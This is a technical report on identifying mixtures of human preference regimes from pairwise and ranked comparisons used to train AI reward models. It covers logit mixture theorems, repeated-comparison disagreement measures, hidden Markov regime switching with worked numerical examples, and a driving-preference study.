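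Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over five or more items is generically identified, meaning that pooled comparisons determine it for almost all parameter values, even when the shares are unknown. They rewrote the model as a system of polynomial equations. The number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values, so they only had to count them at one suitable value. They chose a mixture with item scores (the exponentials of rewards) of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one regime and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 in the other. Computer algebra software found exactly two solutions, which differ only in how the regimes are labeled. For more than five items, they showed that each added item brings a linear system for its two scores, which almost always has one solution.

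This theorem is compatible with the cancellation of opposed regimes, which Zhang and colleagues give as an exception. With five items, a two-regime mixture has nine free parameters. If one regime must be the exact negative of the other, only four reward gaps and a share remain free, so such mixtures have measure zero in the nine-dimensional space. The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that identification fails for some distributions is consistent with the theorem, which establishes identification for almost every pair of regimes but not all.

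Reward functions that nearly cancel when pooled are still a practical problem. Suppose people divide equally between r and −0.9r, and consider a pair whose rewards differ by 2.2 under r. The pooled probability is 51.1%, and its difference from 50% would reach two standard errors only after about 8,600 choices on that pair. Recovering both reward functions would take many more.

The theorem also requires choices on all ten pairs from the same five items. A leaderboard that repeatedly compares the same AI models easily meets this condition. Training data for reward models usually don't meet it when they contain only one or two comparisons per prompt, and an analyst must then use features to connect prompts.

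Rankings contain more information than single comparisons because a person who ranks four responses at one sitting makes several linked choices, presumably in one regime. Pooling the rankings preserves those links. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that full rankings of four or more items identify every mixture of two components. With k components and at most 2k − 1 items, some mixtures remain unidentified. They point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are too few to guarantee that four blocs are identified, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. However, ten items are enough to identify almost all mixtures of up to 24 components.

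Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, studied data that give more information than a single comparison but less than a full ranking. They showed that choices from sets of two and three items leave some two-component mixtures unidentified, and that adding choices from sets of four identifies all of them.

| Data on a fixed list of items | Items needed for two components | Which mixtures are identified | Source |
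|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 5 | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
| Choices among three | 4 | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
| Choices among two, three and four | 4 | All | Zhao and Xia |
| Full rankings | 4 | All | Zhao and colleagues |

### What a third option adds

A third option can help distinguish a mixture of opposed regimes from a population that is indifferent. Suppose one regime favours brevity and the other has exactly opposite preferences, and each accounts for half of the choices. Between a short and a long answer, people in the brevity regime choose the short one with probability 0.9. Now add a medium-length answer with a reward halfway between the two. By the multinomial logit formula, the brevity regime chooses the short, medium and long answers with probabilities of 69%, 23% and 8%, and the opposed regime reverses the order. The medium answer is neither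 regime's favourite, so the pool chooses it only 23% of the time, while a population indifferent to length would choose it 33% of the time. Comparing any two of these answers would give 50% in both populations.

The algebra behind this is simple. Let one option have reward u and let the others all have reward zero. For a small u, the probability of choosing that option is approximately

- ½ + u/4 with two options;
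- ⅓ + 2u/9 + u²/27 with three options.

Averaged over regimes, the u term gives the mean reward and the u² term gives the mean squared reward, and together they give the variance. With two options, the u² term and all other terms with even powers are zero.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that multinomial logit choices identify the entire distribution of weights. They did not assume a number of regimes or a shape for the distribution. One choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for AI feedback, the theorem has four conditions:

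- Each choice set has at least three options.
- The features of the options vary over an open region that includes the point where all of them are zero.
- The weights are independent of the features that a person sees.
- The distribution of weights has finite moments that do not grow too fast, so that the moments determine it.

The condition on moments is mild, since normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it. The condition on features is also weaker than in earlier proofs, which required some feature to take extremely large values. Fox and colleagues require only local variation. However, the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the relevant features and that the reward is linear in them. A reward model built on a language model learns its features from the data, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward functions as an open question.

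Prompts and responses are plausibly independent of the regime when paid raters receive prompts at random. Independence is doubtful when people use an assistant in daily life, because a user in a hurry probably asks different questions from one who is studying. The responses also depend on the regime if the assistant already writes shorter answers for users who seem to be in a hurry.

The theorem is compatible with Zhao and Xia's finding that sets of two and three items are not always enough, because the settings differ. Zhao and Xia consider a fixed list of items with arbitrary scores, which gives only finitely many choice probabilities. Fox and colleagues let features vary continuously and apply the same weights to every choice set, which gives infinitely many.

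Even where the theorem applies, precise estimates may not be possible. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that under these conditions the identification of the cumulative distribution and its quantiles is "irregular", meaning that the data contain zero Fisher information about them. We therefore can't expect errors to shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The share of people who have a negative weight on length is one such quantity. Assuming a small number of regimes makes the problem easier, but the estimates then depend partly on that assumption and not only on the data.

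The most serious weakness is that the argument relies on the exact logit formula, including Luce's choice axiom, which tends to fail for near-duplicates. Suppose people are indifferent to length and treat two nearly identical long answers as one option. If they are offered both long answers and a short one, they choose the short answer 50% of the time and each long answer 25%. An analyst who trusts the formula would conclude that half of people strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, since that mixture gives the same percentages. Near-duplicates could easily occur when one language model writes all the responses. It would therefore be wise to check the axiom on data from a single person in a stable state, or at least to avoid closely similar options.

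### An experiment with opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated people. They used 990 short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Each simulated person had a weight for each trait, and a phrase's reward was its score times the person's weight for that trait. Three personalities made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The first had weights of 3 on openness, 2 on extraversion and −2.5 on neuroticism, and the second had the same weights with the signs reversed. The third had weights of 2 on both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each person made only one choice, from either two or three phrases.

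With two options, the opposed personalities cancel. If s and q are the first and third personalities' probabilities of choosing a given phrase, the pooled probability is

0.3s + 0.3(1 − s) + 0.4q = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Again, we would see the same data if 40% of people had the third personality and the rest flipped coins, so no method could recover the first two personalities from it.

The researchers trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type, then retrains one copy per type using those probabilities as weights. They then scored each personality with whichever copy suited it best. The table gives the percentage of choices that copy predicted correctly.

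| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Types inferred, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Types inferred, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

The results fit the theory. With two options, accuracy on the two opposed personalities is close to the 50% of random guessing, and adding a third option raises it by 6.9 points for one and 3.4 for the other. Accuracy on the third personality, which the cancellation does not affect, does not improve.

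However, the evidence is weak. The evaluation used 256 examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gains are not much larger than the noise. A choice among three phrases also carries more information than a choice between two, even where there is no identification problem. A simpler method that groups people by the text they chose also did slightly better with three options, for all three personalities. A control population without opposed types would help separate the effect of identifiability from the effect of extra information. Even with three options, the algorithm remained far below the accuracy it could reach with known types, so identifiability in theory was of limited help with one choice per person.

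### Lasting differences, noise and forced choices

All the results so far assume that choices follow a logit formula. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop this assumption and ask what can be learned about a single question with two possible answers. They describe the population with three numbers.

- The overall lean, μ, is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second.
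- Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance across people of each person's own average lean.
- The no-preference share, α, is how often people would decline to pick either response if they could. It includes ties, refusals and cases where someone finds the responses impossible to compare.

When the interface forces a choice, people without a preference flip a fair coin in this model. The probability of choosing the first response is then (1 + μ)/2, so pooled choices identify μ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

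α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits arise because a person who has no preference with probability a can lean at most 1 − a in either direction. A 50/50 split could come from pure noise (τ = 0, α = 0), two permanent camps of equal size (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody having a preference (τ = 0, α = 1).

The hurried or studying user chose the short answer 70% of the time, which gives μ = 0.4. The table shows four populations that produce the same pooled figure.

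| Population | τ | α | Same person gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the short answer with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 70% always want the short answer, 30% always want the detailed one | 0.84 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% always want the short answer, 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% |
| On each occasion, everyone wants the short answer with probability 0.4 and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% |

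Asking the same person twice identifies τ, which is the covariance between the two answers when they are coded as +1 and −1. Saravanan and colleagues also express τ in terms of disagreement. Two different people disagree more often than one person does with themselves, and the difference between the two rates is τ/2. In all four populations, two random people disagree 42% of the time. In the population with two permanent camps, one person asked twice never disagrees with themselves, so τ = 2 × 0.42 = 0.84.

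Self-disagreement is 42% in both the first and last populations in the table, so repeated comparisons cannot distinguish them. Letting people abstain can, since 60% would abstain in the last population and nobody would in the first. But abstention alone cannot distinguish the first population from the two permanent camps, where nobody abstains either. An analyst needs both kinds of data to identify all three numbers.

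Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers average out disagreement caused by noise, personalise the assistant where differences last, and ask for more information or abstain where many people have no preference. In simulations where these three cases produced matching pooled data, a rule based on pooled choices alone picked the right action about as often as chance. Only combining repeated comparisons with raters' abstentions recovered all three actions reliably. The simulations follow the model's assumptions exactly, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real raters.

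If τ and α are each at least 0.1 away from the thresholds that separate the actions, the formal guarantee of choosing correctly on one question with 95% probability requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 pooled choices and 1,000 answers with an option to abstain. These are worst-case figures. Estimating τ to within a standard error of 0.05 takes only about 400 repeated pairs if μ is already well known. An analyst who needs only the average of τ over many questions can spread the repeated pairs across them, because the difference between the two disagreement rates averages in the same way.

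Real raters may violate the assumptions. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would inflate τ. Someone without a preference may tend to pick the longer response or the one on the left instead of flipping a fair coin. In that case, even μ mixes real preferences with guessing habits. If raters can abstain, some who have a preference may do so to save effort, while others who click through without reading may never abstain.

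Repeated comparisons are also useful when preferences differ. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many are needed to rank AI models by their users' average utility. An analyst can use a user's repeated choices on one task to estimate that user's choice probability, convert it to a reward gap, and average that gap with those of other users. A pooled probability does not give the average reward gap, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

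The method of Saravanan and colleagues assumes that a person's type stays the same between the two answers, which is false for someone who switches between regimes. Suppose everyone switches between hurry and study like the user in the example. People do not differ in any lasting way, so τ should be zero. But if we repeat the question at the next comparison, a person disagrees with themselves only 31% of the time, while two different people disagree 42% of the time. The formula then gives an estimate of τ = 0.22. If we wait ten comparisons before repeating the question, the estimate is less than 0.01. With only a single round of immediate repeats, we would mistake a passing regime for a lasting difference between people.

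## What repeated comparisons from one person reveal

When someone makes two comparisons a minute apart, both usually come from the same regime. Pooling discards this link, but recording who made each comparison and in what order preserves it. With two regimes, three consecutive comparisons are enough to recover the choice probabilities in each regime and the switching rule. More regimes require more varied questions or longer records.

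### A theorem about three consecutive choices

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved the main result. Applied to choices, it has four conditions:

- The analyst knows the number of regimes, K.
- The regimes are in equilibrium, so the probability of each regime at any comparison equals its long-run share.
- The transition matrix has full rank.
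- The choice distributions of the K regimes are linearly independent.

The distribution of three consecutive choices then identifies every choice probability and the whole transition matrix, up to label switching.

Full rank means that no row of the transition matrix is a weighted combination of the others. With two regimes, the determinant of the matrix equals the persistence, so the condition only rules out a persistence of zero. With three or more, it can fail even when the person's choices are clearly linked over time. Suppose someone alternates between hurry and leisure, and during leisure is randomly either curious or bored, independently before each comparison. The curious and bored rows of the matrix are then identical. The choices reveal the average behaviour during leisure, but many pairs of curious and bored reward functions would produce that average. *Nonparametric identification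 and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) gives examples of this kind to show why the full-rank condition is needed.

Linear independence is the same requirement applied to choice probabilities. Two regimes satisfy it whenever their choice probabilities differ. Adding a third regime in which the user picks the short answer with probability 0.6 would violate it, because 0.6 is halfway between the hurried regime's 0.9 and the studying regime's 0.3.

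The proof starts from the person's regime at the middle of the three comparisons. Given that regime, the previous, middle and next choices are independent, so the distribution of triples is a mixture of K products, one for each possible middle regime. For the hurried or studying user, the products are as follows.

| Regime at the middle comparison | Share | Previous choice is short | Middle choice is short | Next choice is short |
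|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2/3 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Studying | 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

If a user is hurried now, their next choice is short with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Their previous choice was short with the same probability, because a two-regime chain in equilibrium has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time.

Gassiat and colleagues then use Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, which Allman and colleagues had earlier applied to hidden Markov models. If the K distributions in each of the three positions are linearly independent, the table splits into K products in only one way. The fourth condition guarantees linear independence for the middle position. The previous and next choices follow mixtures of the same K distributions, and full rank keeps those mixtures linearly independent too. We can therefore recover each regime's choice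 probabilities from the middle position and the transition matrix from the next position. For example, solving 0.84 = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) gives a = 0.9, the probability of staying hurried.

Two consecutive choices are not enough in general to identify the regimes, because a two-way table, like any matrix, can be factorised in many ways. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour, 2015) considers two ways to collect triples of consecutive observations: taking a separate triple from each of many independent sequences, or taking every overlapping triple from one long sequence. If the separate triples come from different people, the analyst must assume that everyone has the same regimes and switching rule, an assumption that a long record from one person avoids.

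### Solving for the regimes

With two regimes, we can solve for the unknowns by hand. Suppose the hurried or studying user answers the same question repeatedly, and let y be 1 for a short choice and 0 for a detailed one. A long record gives four numbers:

- the mean, μ = 0.7;
- the covariance between consecutive choices, c₁ = 0.056;
- the covariance between choices two comparisons apart, c₂ = 0.0392;
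- the third centred moment, m = −0.00784, which is the average of (y₁ − μ)(y₂ − μ)(y₃ − μ) over three consecutive choices.

These are another way of writing four frequencies. The user picks the short answer 70% of the time in a single comparison, 54.6% of the time in both of two consecutive comparisons, 52.9% of the time in both the first and third of three comparisons, and 44.1% of the time in all three.

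Let d be the difference between the current regime's choice probability and the mean. It is +0.2 when the user is hurried and −0.4 when studying. Its average over time is zero, and its variance is the between-regime variance, C. If λ is the persistence, the expected value of d after n more comparisons is λⁿd. Choices are independent given the regimes, so the covariance between choices n comparisons apart is

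cₙ = Cλⁿ.

The first two covariances therefore give the persistence and the between-regime variance:

λ = c₂/c₁ = 0.0392/0.056 = 0.7 and C = c₁²/c₂ = 0.056²/0.0392 = 0.08.

The third moment reveals how unequal the two regimes are. Given the middle regime, both neighbouring choices deviate from the mean by λd on average, so m = λ²E[d³]. Call the two possible values of d d₁ and d₂. Both satisfy the equation

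d² = (d₁ + d₂)d − d₁d₂.

Averaging both sides gives C = −d₁d₂, because the average of d is zero. Multiplying by d first and then averaging gives E[d³] = (d₁ + d₂)C. Write D for the sum d₁ + d₂. Then

D = m/(λ²C) = −0.00784/(0.49 × 0.08) = −0.2,

and the gap between the two choice probabilities is

d₁ − d₂ = √(D² − 4d₁d₂) = √(4C + D²) = √(0.32 + 0.04) = 0.6.

The two deviations sum to −0.2 and differ by 0.6, so they are 0.2 and −0.4, and the choice probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. The deviations, weighted by the regimes' shares, must average to zero, so the hurried share is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The probability of staying in a regime is λ + (1 − λ) times its share, which gives 0.9 and 0.8. The reward gaps are the log-odds of the choice probabilities, +2.20 and −0.85. Critch (2012), in *Binary Hidden Markov Models and Varieties*, derives equivalent formulas with computer algebra.

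At zero persistence, c₁, c₂ and m are all zero, and the formula for λ becomes 0/0. Only the mean is left, so any two regimes whose choice probabilities average 0.7 would fit the data. The signal also fades quickly as persistence falls. At a persistence of 0.1, with everything else unchanged, the third moment would be −0.00016, about a fiftieth of its value at a persistence of 0.7.

When persistence is not zero, consecutive choices reveal opposed regimes that cancel out in pooled data. Suppose a user spends half the time in each of two regimes, with choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the persistence is 0.7. The mean is 0.5, the same as for an indifferent person, but the first two covariances are 0.112 and 0.0784, whereas an indifferent person's would be zero. The third moment is zero, so D = 0, and the formulas give a gap of √(4 × 0.16) = 0.8.

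The third moment is the hardest of the four numbers to measure. A user with equal shares, choice probabilities of 0.98 and 0.42, and the same persistence of 0.7 would have the same mean and covariances as the hurried or studying user. Only their third moments would differ, and the equal-shares user's would be zero. It takes about 850 separate triples for a third moment of −0.00784 to be two standard errors from zero.

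Critch also drops the equilibrium assumption. Suppose many users start a session in a hurry. They pick the short answer 90% of the time at the first comparison, 84% at the second and 79.8% at the third. The second drop is 0.7 times the first, so the persistence is 0.7. This calculation requires knowing each comparison's position in the session, but not which choices came from the same person. However, it assumes that regimes alone cause the trend, and fatigue could produce a similar one.

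Three choices from a person in equilibrium give four independent numbers for four unknowns, so they can barely test the model. A fourth choice raises the total to eight, and the model must correctly predict the four additional numbers. One of these is the covariance between the first and fourth choices, which should be 0.08 × 0.7³ = 0.0274. Critch proposes a similar test, which rejects the model if the solution contains impossible probabilities or fails to reproduce the distribution of longer sequences.

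A user who remembers earlier answers violates the assumption that past choices do not directly affect later ones. For example, someone with no regimes might copy their previous answer with some fixed probability and otherwise pick the short answer with probability 0.7. The covariance between their answers also decays geometrically, so the copying looks like regime persistence. The formulas then return choice probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, however often the person copies. An estimate of two regimes that both make deterministic choices is therefore a warning sign that the user may be copying earlier answers. Changing the topic between questions, while keeping the same contrast between a short and a detailed answer, should make it harder to copy from memory.

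### When there are more than two regimes

A choice distribution over m options is a list of m probabilities, and at most m such lists can be linearly independent. Three repetitions of the same two-option question can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions for at most two regimes. With three regimes, the model has nine unknowns (three choice probabilities and six transition probabilities), but the distribution of three consecutive choices gives only four numbers, which is too few to identify the model.

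The most direct remedy is to offer more options, since a choice among five responses allows up to five regimes. Another is to ask several questions in quick succession and treat the answers as a single observation. Vinayagasothy, Haddis and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to such blocks in *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates*. Their data record which US counties had a gun death each week, so each week provides thousands of yes-or-no answers. They show that with n yes-or-no items per period, three periods identify up to 2ⁿ regimes for almost all parameter values. Three different questions per block would therefore allow up to eight regimes. Asking the same question n times allows at most n + 1 regimes, because only the number of short choices in the block is informative, and that number can take n + 1 values.

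Blocks work only if the person stays in one regime throughout. The hurried user would stay in one regime for three questions with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and the studying user with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Blocks therefore suit regimes that last for hours better than those that last for a few comparisons.

The analyst can also vary the question from one comparison to the next. If each question is drawn at random from a list of Q two-option questions, independently of the regime, each observation consists of the question and its answer, and up to Q + 1 regimes can be linearly independent. Suppose one question offers a short or a detailed answer and another offers a friendly or a formal one. The table shows three regimes that the first question alone could not separate.

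| Regime | Chooses the short answer | Chooses the friendly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Studying | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chatting | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The chatting regime is halfway between the other two on length but not on tone. With two questions, the condition is that the three regimes, plotted as points, do not lie on a straight line.

Learning a reward function requires varied questions, since repeating one question gives only one reward gap per regime. Vinayagasothy and colleagues describe a version of their model in which each regime has its own logistic regression, the same form as a Bradley-Terry model with features. This version requires that no feature be a linear combination of the others across the data. For example, if longer answers are always more accurate in proportion to their extra length, no number of comparisons can distinguish a preference for length from a preference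 for accuracy.

Longer records can also replace linear independence. Allman and colleagues proved that 2K − 1 consecutive answers to a two-option question identify K regimes for almost all parameter values. Five answers are therefore enough for three regimes, and eleven for six. With three options, five answers are enough for six regimes. Allman and colleagues keep the middle answer as one observation, combine all the answers before it into a second, and combine all those after it into a third. In *Generic Identification of Binary-Valued Hidden Markov Processes*, Schönhuth (2011) obtains the same 2K − 1 for two options without assuming equilibrium.

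"Almost all" leaves open whether a particular person is an exception. Alexandrovich and colleagues resolve this, assuming only that the transition matrix has full rank, the regimes are all distinct, and the chain can reach every regime from every other without following a fixed cycle. In equilibrium, 2K + 1 consecutive choices then identify all the parameters. The chatting user's 0.6 is no longer a problem, even when length is the only question. They also show that the distribution of the whole record identifies the number of regimes.

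| Data from one person | Largest number of regimes | Consecutive observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One question with m options | m | 3 |
| Blocks of n repeats of a two-option question | n + 1 | 3 blocks |
| Blocks of n different two-option questions | 2ⁿ | 3 blocks |
| Random draws from Q two-option questions | Q + 1 | 3 |
| One two-option question, almost all parameter values | any K | 2K − 1 |
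| One two-option question, all regimes distinct | any K | 2K + 1 |

Two regimes with identical choice probabilities can be impossible to tell apart, no matter how many comparisons a person makes. For example, if someone makes the same choices when hurried at work and when hurried at home, and is equally likely to leave either state, the two states behave as a single regime. Treating them as one does not harm the learned reward, because their choice probabilities are the same.

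### Covariance over longer gaps

The covariance between a person's choices at different gaps helps distinguish regimes from permanent types and from drift. With permanent types, the covariance across a population is the same at every gap. The table compares four populations, in each of which 70% of choices are short on average. In the third, people switch as the hurried or studying user does, but their long-run averages also differ from person to person, with a variance of 0.04.

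| Population | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent types with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Everyone switches, persistence 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| People switch and also differ | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| Everyone alternates between spells of exactly 10 and 5 | 0.056 | 0.032 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

With K > 2 regimes, the covariance is usually a sum of up to K − 1 geometric terms, one for each eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1. It can oscillate if the person tends to visit the regimes in a fixed order.

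Preferences can drift in several ways. If people start out alike and their reward gaps then drift with no tendency to return, the covariance between two of a person's reward gaps depends on how long the drift had lasted by the earlier comparison, not on the distance between the two, so it grows as the record gets longer. If preferences move smoothly around a mean, the covariance is nearly flat over the shortest distances, because preferences barely change between neighbouring comparisons. A geometrically decaying covariance drops most at the first step.

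But some drift produces nearly the same curve as switching. If the reward gap keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the mean at each step, plus a small random disturbance, its covariance decays geometrically, and the covariance of the choices does so approximately. To distinguish this from two regimes, an analyst needs to know whether the choice probability takes only two values, and could in principle find out from four answers in quick succession. For a given variance C and third moment CD, the average of d⁴ is smallest when d takes exactly two values, and that minimum is C² + CD². For the hurried or studying user, it is 0.0096. A drifting user with the same variance and third moment would have a higher average.

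People who both differ and switch cause a more practical difficulty. If everyone has the same persistence and between-regime variance, and V is the variance of people's long-run averages, the covariance is

cₙ = V + Cλⁿ.

It falls towards V instead of zero. An analyst who ignored the differences between people would estimate a persistence of 0.0792/0.096 = 0.83 for the third population in the table, although everyone in it has a persistence of 0.7. Four consecutive choices per person solve the problem, because V drops out of the differences:

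λ = (c₂ − c₃)/(c₁ − c₂) = (0.0792 − 0.0674)/(0.096 − 0.0792) = 0.7.

This correction fails if people also differ in how persistent their regimes are. The average of a fast and a slow decay drops quickly at first and then levels off, much like the curve for people who switch regimes and also differ from one another.

A single large chain can also describe such a population. With two types of two regimes each, the chain has four regimes and zero probability of moving between types. The theorem of Gassiat and colleagues still applies to triples from many people if all four regimes have positive shares and linearly independent choice distributions. A single two-option question cannot produce four linearly independent distributions, but three questions drawn at random can. A long record from one person would reveal only the two regimes of that person's type, which is enough to personalise an assistant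 but not to describe the population.

### Spells that do not end at random

In a Markov chain, a spell is equally likely to end at every comparison, so its length follows a geometric distribution. Semi-Markov models remove this restriction by giving each regime its own distribution of spell lengths. With only two regimes, these distributions fully specify how users switch, since a user who leaves one regime always enters the other.

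Three consecutive choices are not enough to detect that spell lengths are not geometric. The last population in the table alternates between exactly 10 comparisons in a hurry and exactly 5 while studying. Its average spell lengths and its covariance at a gap of one match those of the hurried or studying user. Applied to this population, the formulas give a persistence of 0.57 and choice probabilities of 0.93 and 0.27, instead of the true 0.9 and 0.3. The resulting Markov model still reproduces the distribution of triples exactly. The model first fails at a gap of three, where it predicts a covariance of 0.018 instead of the true 0.008. At a gap of 15, the population has completed a full cycle and its true covariance is back at 0.08.

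Suherlan, Porcu and Maruotti (2026), in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, give conditions that identify a semi-Markov model for sequences of curves, such as daily pollution profiles. The analyst must know the number of regimes, and the record must be long enough to determine the distribution of spell lengths. They also assume that each record starts at the beginning of a spell. That assumption is doubtful for an AI assistant, because a user may open it halfway through an evening of revision. The first observed spell is then the remainder of a longer one, and the analyst needs a separate distribution for its length.

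In simulations with geometric spells and no outliers, Suherlan and colleagues found that using the order of the observations raised the agreement between estimated and true regimes from 0.77 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Modelling spell lengths explicitly brought smaller gains in a second set of simulations, where the spells were not geometric. In simulations from *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026), estimates of spell length that assumed no particular distribution were erratic when the regimes overlapped, and became more stable as the regimes moved further apart. Regimes overlap heavily in two-option choices, since even the hurried user picks the detailed answer one time in ten.

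Spells may also look non-geometric because switching probabilities change over time. Suherlan and colleagues found in real data that such changes can create an apparent effect of spell length. If a user always stops studying at ten in the evening, the chance of stopping rises during the session because ten o'clock is approaching, not because of the time already spent studying.

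## What identifies the switching rule

Constant switching probabilities assume that a user's chance of becoming hurried does not depend on outside events or the assistant's answers. In practice, a message from a colleague or a rambling answer from the assistant can put someone in a hurry. The switching rule then needs a separate transition matrix for each kind of event or answer, and the data must show what people choose after each kind.

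### Events that the analyst can see

Suppose we know from a long record that hurried users choose the short answer with probability 0.9 and studying users with probability 0.3, and that calendar reminders sometimes arrive between two comparisons. Users choose the short answer 70% of the time before a reminder and 80% of the time after it, and they choose it both times in 58.8% of cases.

These three numbers give the transition matrix for reminders. Subtracting 0.3 from a share of short choices and dividing by 0.6 gives the share of hurried users, which is 66.7% before the reminder and 83.3% after it. The covariance between the two choices is 0.588 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.028. Dividing by 0.6² gives a covariance of 0.078 between the regimes, and dividing that by the variance of the earlier regime, (2/3) × (1/3), gives a persistence of 0.35. Only one transition matrix has this persistence and raises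 the hurried share from 66.7% to 83.3%. In that matrix, a hurried user stays hurried with probability 0.95 and a studying user becomes hurried with probability 0.60.

We needed three consecutive comparisons to discover the regimes, but once we know the choice probabilities, pairs of consecutive comparisons are enough to find the effect of each type of event. The calculation assumes that a reminder changes choices only by changing the regime.

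### Driving moods and linked questions

The closest precedent for switching that depends on what a person has just seen comes from robotics. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a method for learning how people want a self-driving car to behave, which Bıyık developed with Chandrayee Basu, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. Someone stuck behind a slow driver may start to care more about speed and less about keeping a distance. Bıyık models this with a few moods (regimes, in this report's terms) and uses "reward dynamics" to mean the reward functions and the switching rule together.

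Let Φ(ξ) be the features of a short driving clip ξ, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. In mood m, the reward of the clip is wₘ·Φ(ξ), and people choose between clips by the logit formula. A second set of weights, θₘ, measures how strongly a clip draws the viewer into mood m. For example, a calm driver whom another car cuts off may think that a more aggressive driver would have closed the gap, and become aggressive. The probability of moving from mood m to mood m′ after watching ξ is

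P(m′ | m, ξ) = G(m, m′) exp(θₘ′·Φ(ξ)) / Σₖ G(m, k) exp(θₖ·Φ(ξ)).

G is a transition matrix that the designer chooses in advance to represent people's natural tendency to change mood. If G is the identity matrix, moods never change. The designer can also set entries to zero to rule out particular changes, such as going from defensive to offensive driving without a neutral mood in between.

With two moods, the formula becomes

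log-odds of mood 1 next = log(G(m, 1)/G(m, 2)) + (θ₁ − θ₂)·Φ(ξ).

The G term depends on the present mood and the θ term on the clip. For the hurried or studying user, suppose G is the usual transition matrix and a rambling answer adds 1 to the log-odds of hurry. The probability that a hurried user stays hurried then rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and the probability that a studying user becomes hurried rises from 0.20 to 0.40.

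An isolated comparison doesn't show what put the person in a mood, so Bıyık links comparisons in a sequence. The person watches a clip meant to set the mood, chooses between two continuations of it, and then chooses between two continuations of the clip they picked. The analyst therefore has a record of what the person experienced before each choice.

In the version that Bıyık implemented, there are two moods and every entry of G is ½. The G term is then zero, so the next mood depends only on the clip just watched and not on the previous mood. If q₀ is the opening clip and q₁ and q₂ are the two choices, their probability splits into separate factors:

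P(q₁, q₂ | q₀) = P(q₁ | q₀) × P(q₂ | q₁), where P(qⱼ | qⱼ₋₁) = Σₘ P(m | qⱼ₋₁) P(qⱼ | m).

Moods do not persist in this version, so the theorem about three consecutive choices does not apply. Identification comes entirely from varied experience, because different clips put people in each mood with different probabilities.

Leaving out persistence can produce a false switching rule. Suppose the hurried or studying user switches with constant probabilities, whatever the assistant writes. The probability that the user is hurried at the next comparison is 0.80 after choosing a short answer and 0.36 after choosing a detailed one, only because hurried users choose short answers and tend to stay hurried. In a model without persistence, this difference would look like an effect of reading short answers. In Bıyık's design, the opening clip is not subject to this error because the viewer did not choose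 it, but the clip before the final choice is.

### Simulated drivers and ten real people

Bıyık measured success by the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In a test with unrestricted features and five simulated users who always chose the more likely option, the estimates of w₁, w₂ and θ₁ − θ₂ all converged towards their true values. The driving tests used a database of 10,000 randomly generated linked questions. Selecting the questions that would rule out the most parameter values sped up learning for one of the two moods, compared with drawing questions at random.

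Five more simulated users made noisy choices. The method again recovered all the weights, but it learned θ₁ − θ₂ more slowly than the rewards. It also learned a mood's reward faster when the user was in that mood more often. These users changed mood according to the formula without persistence, so the test could not reveal the error described above.

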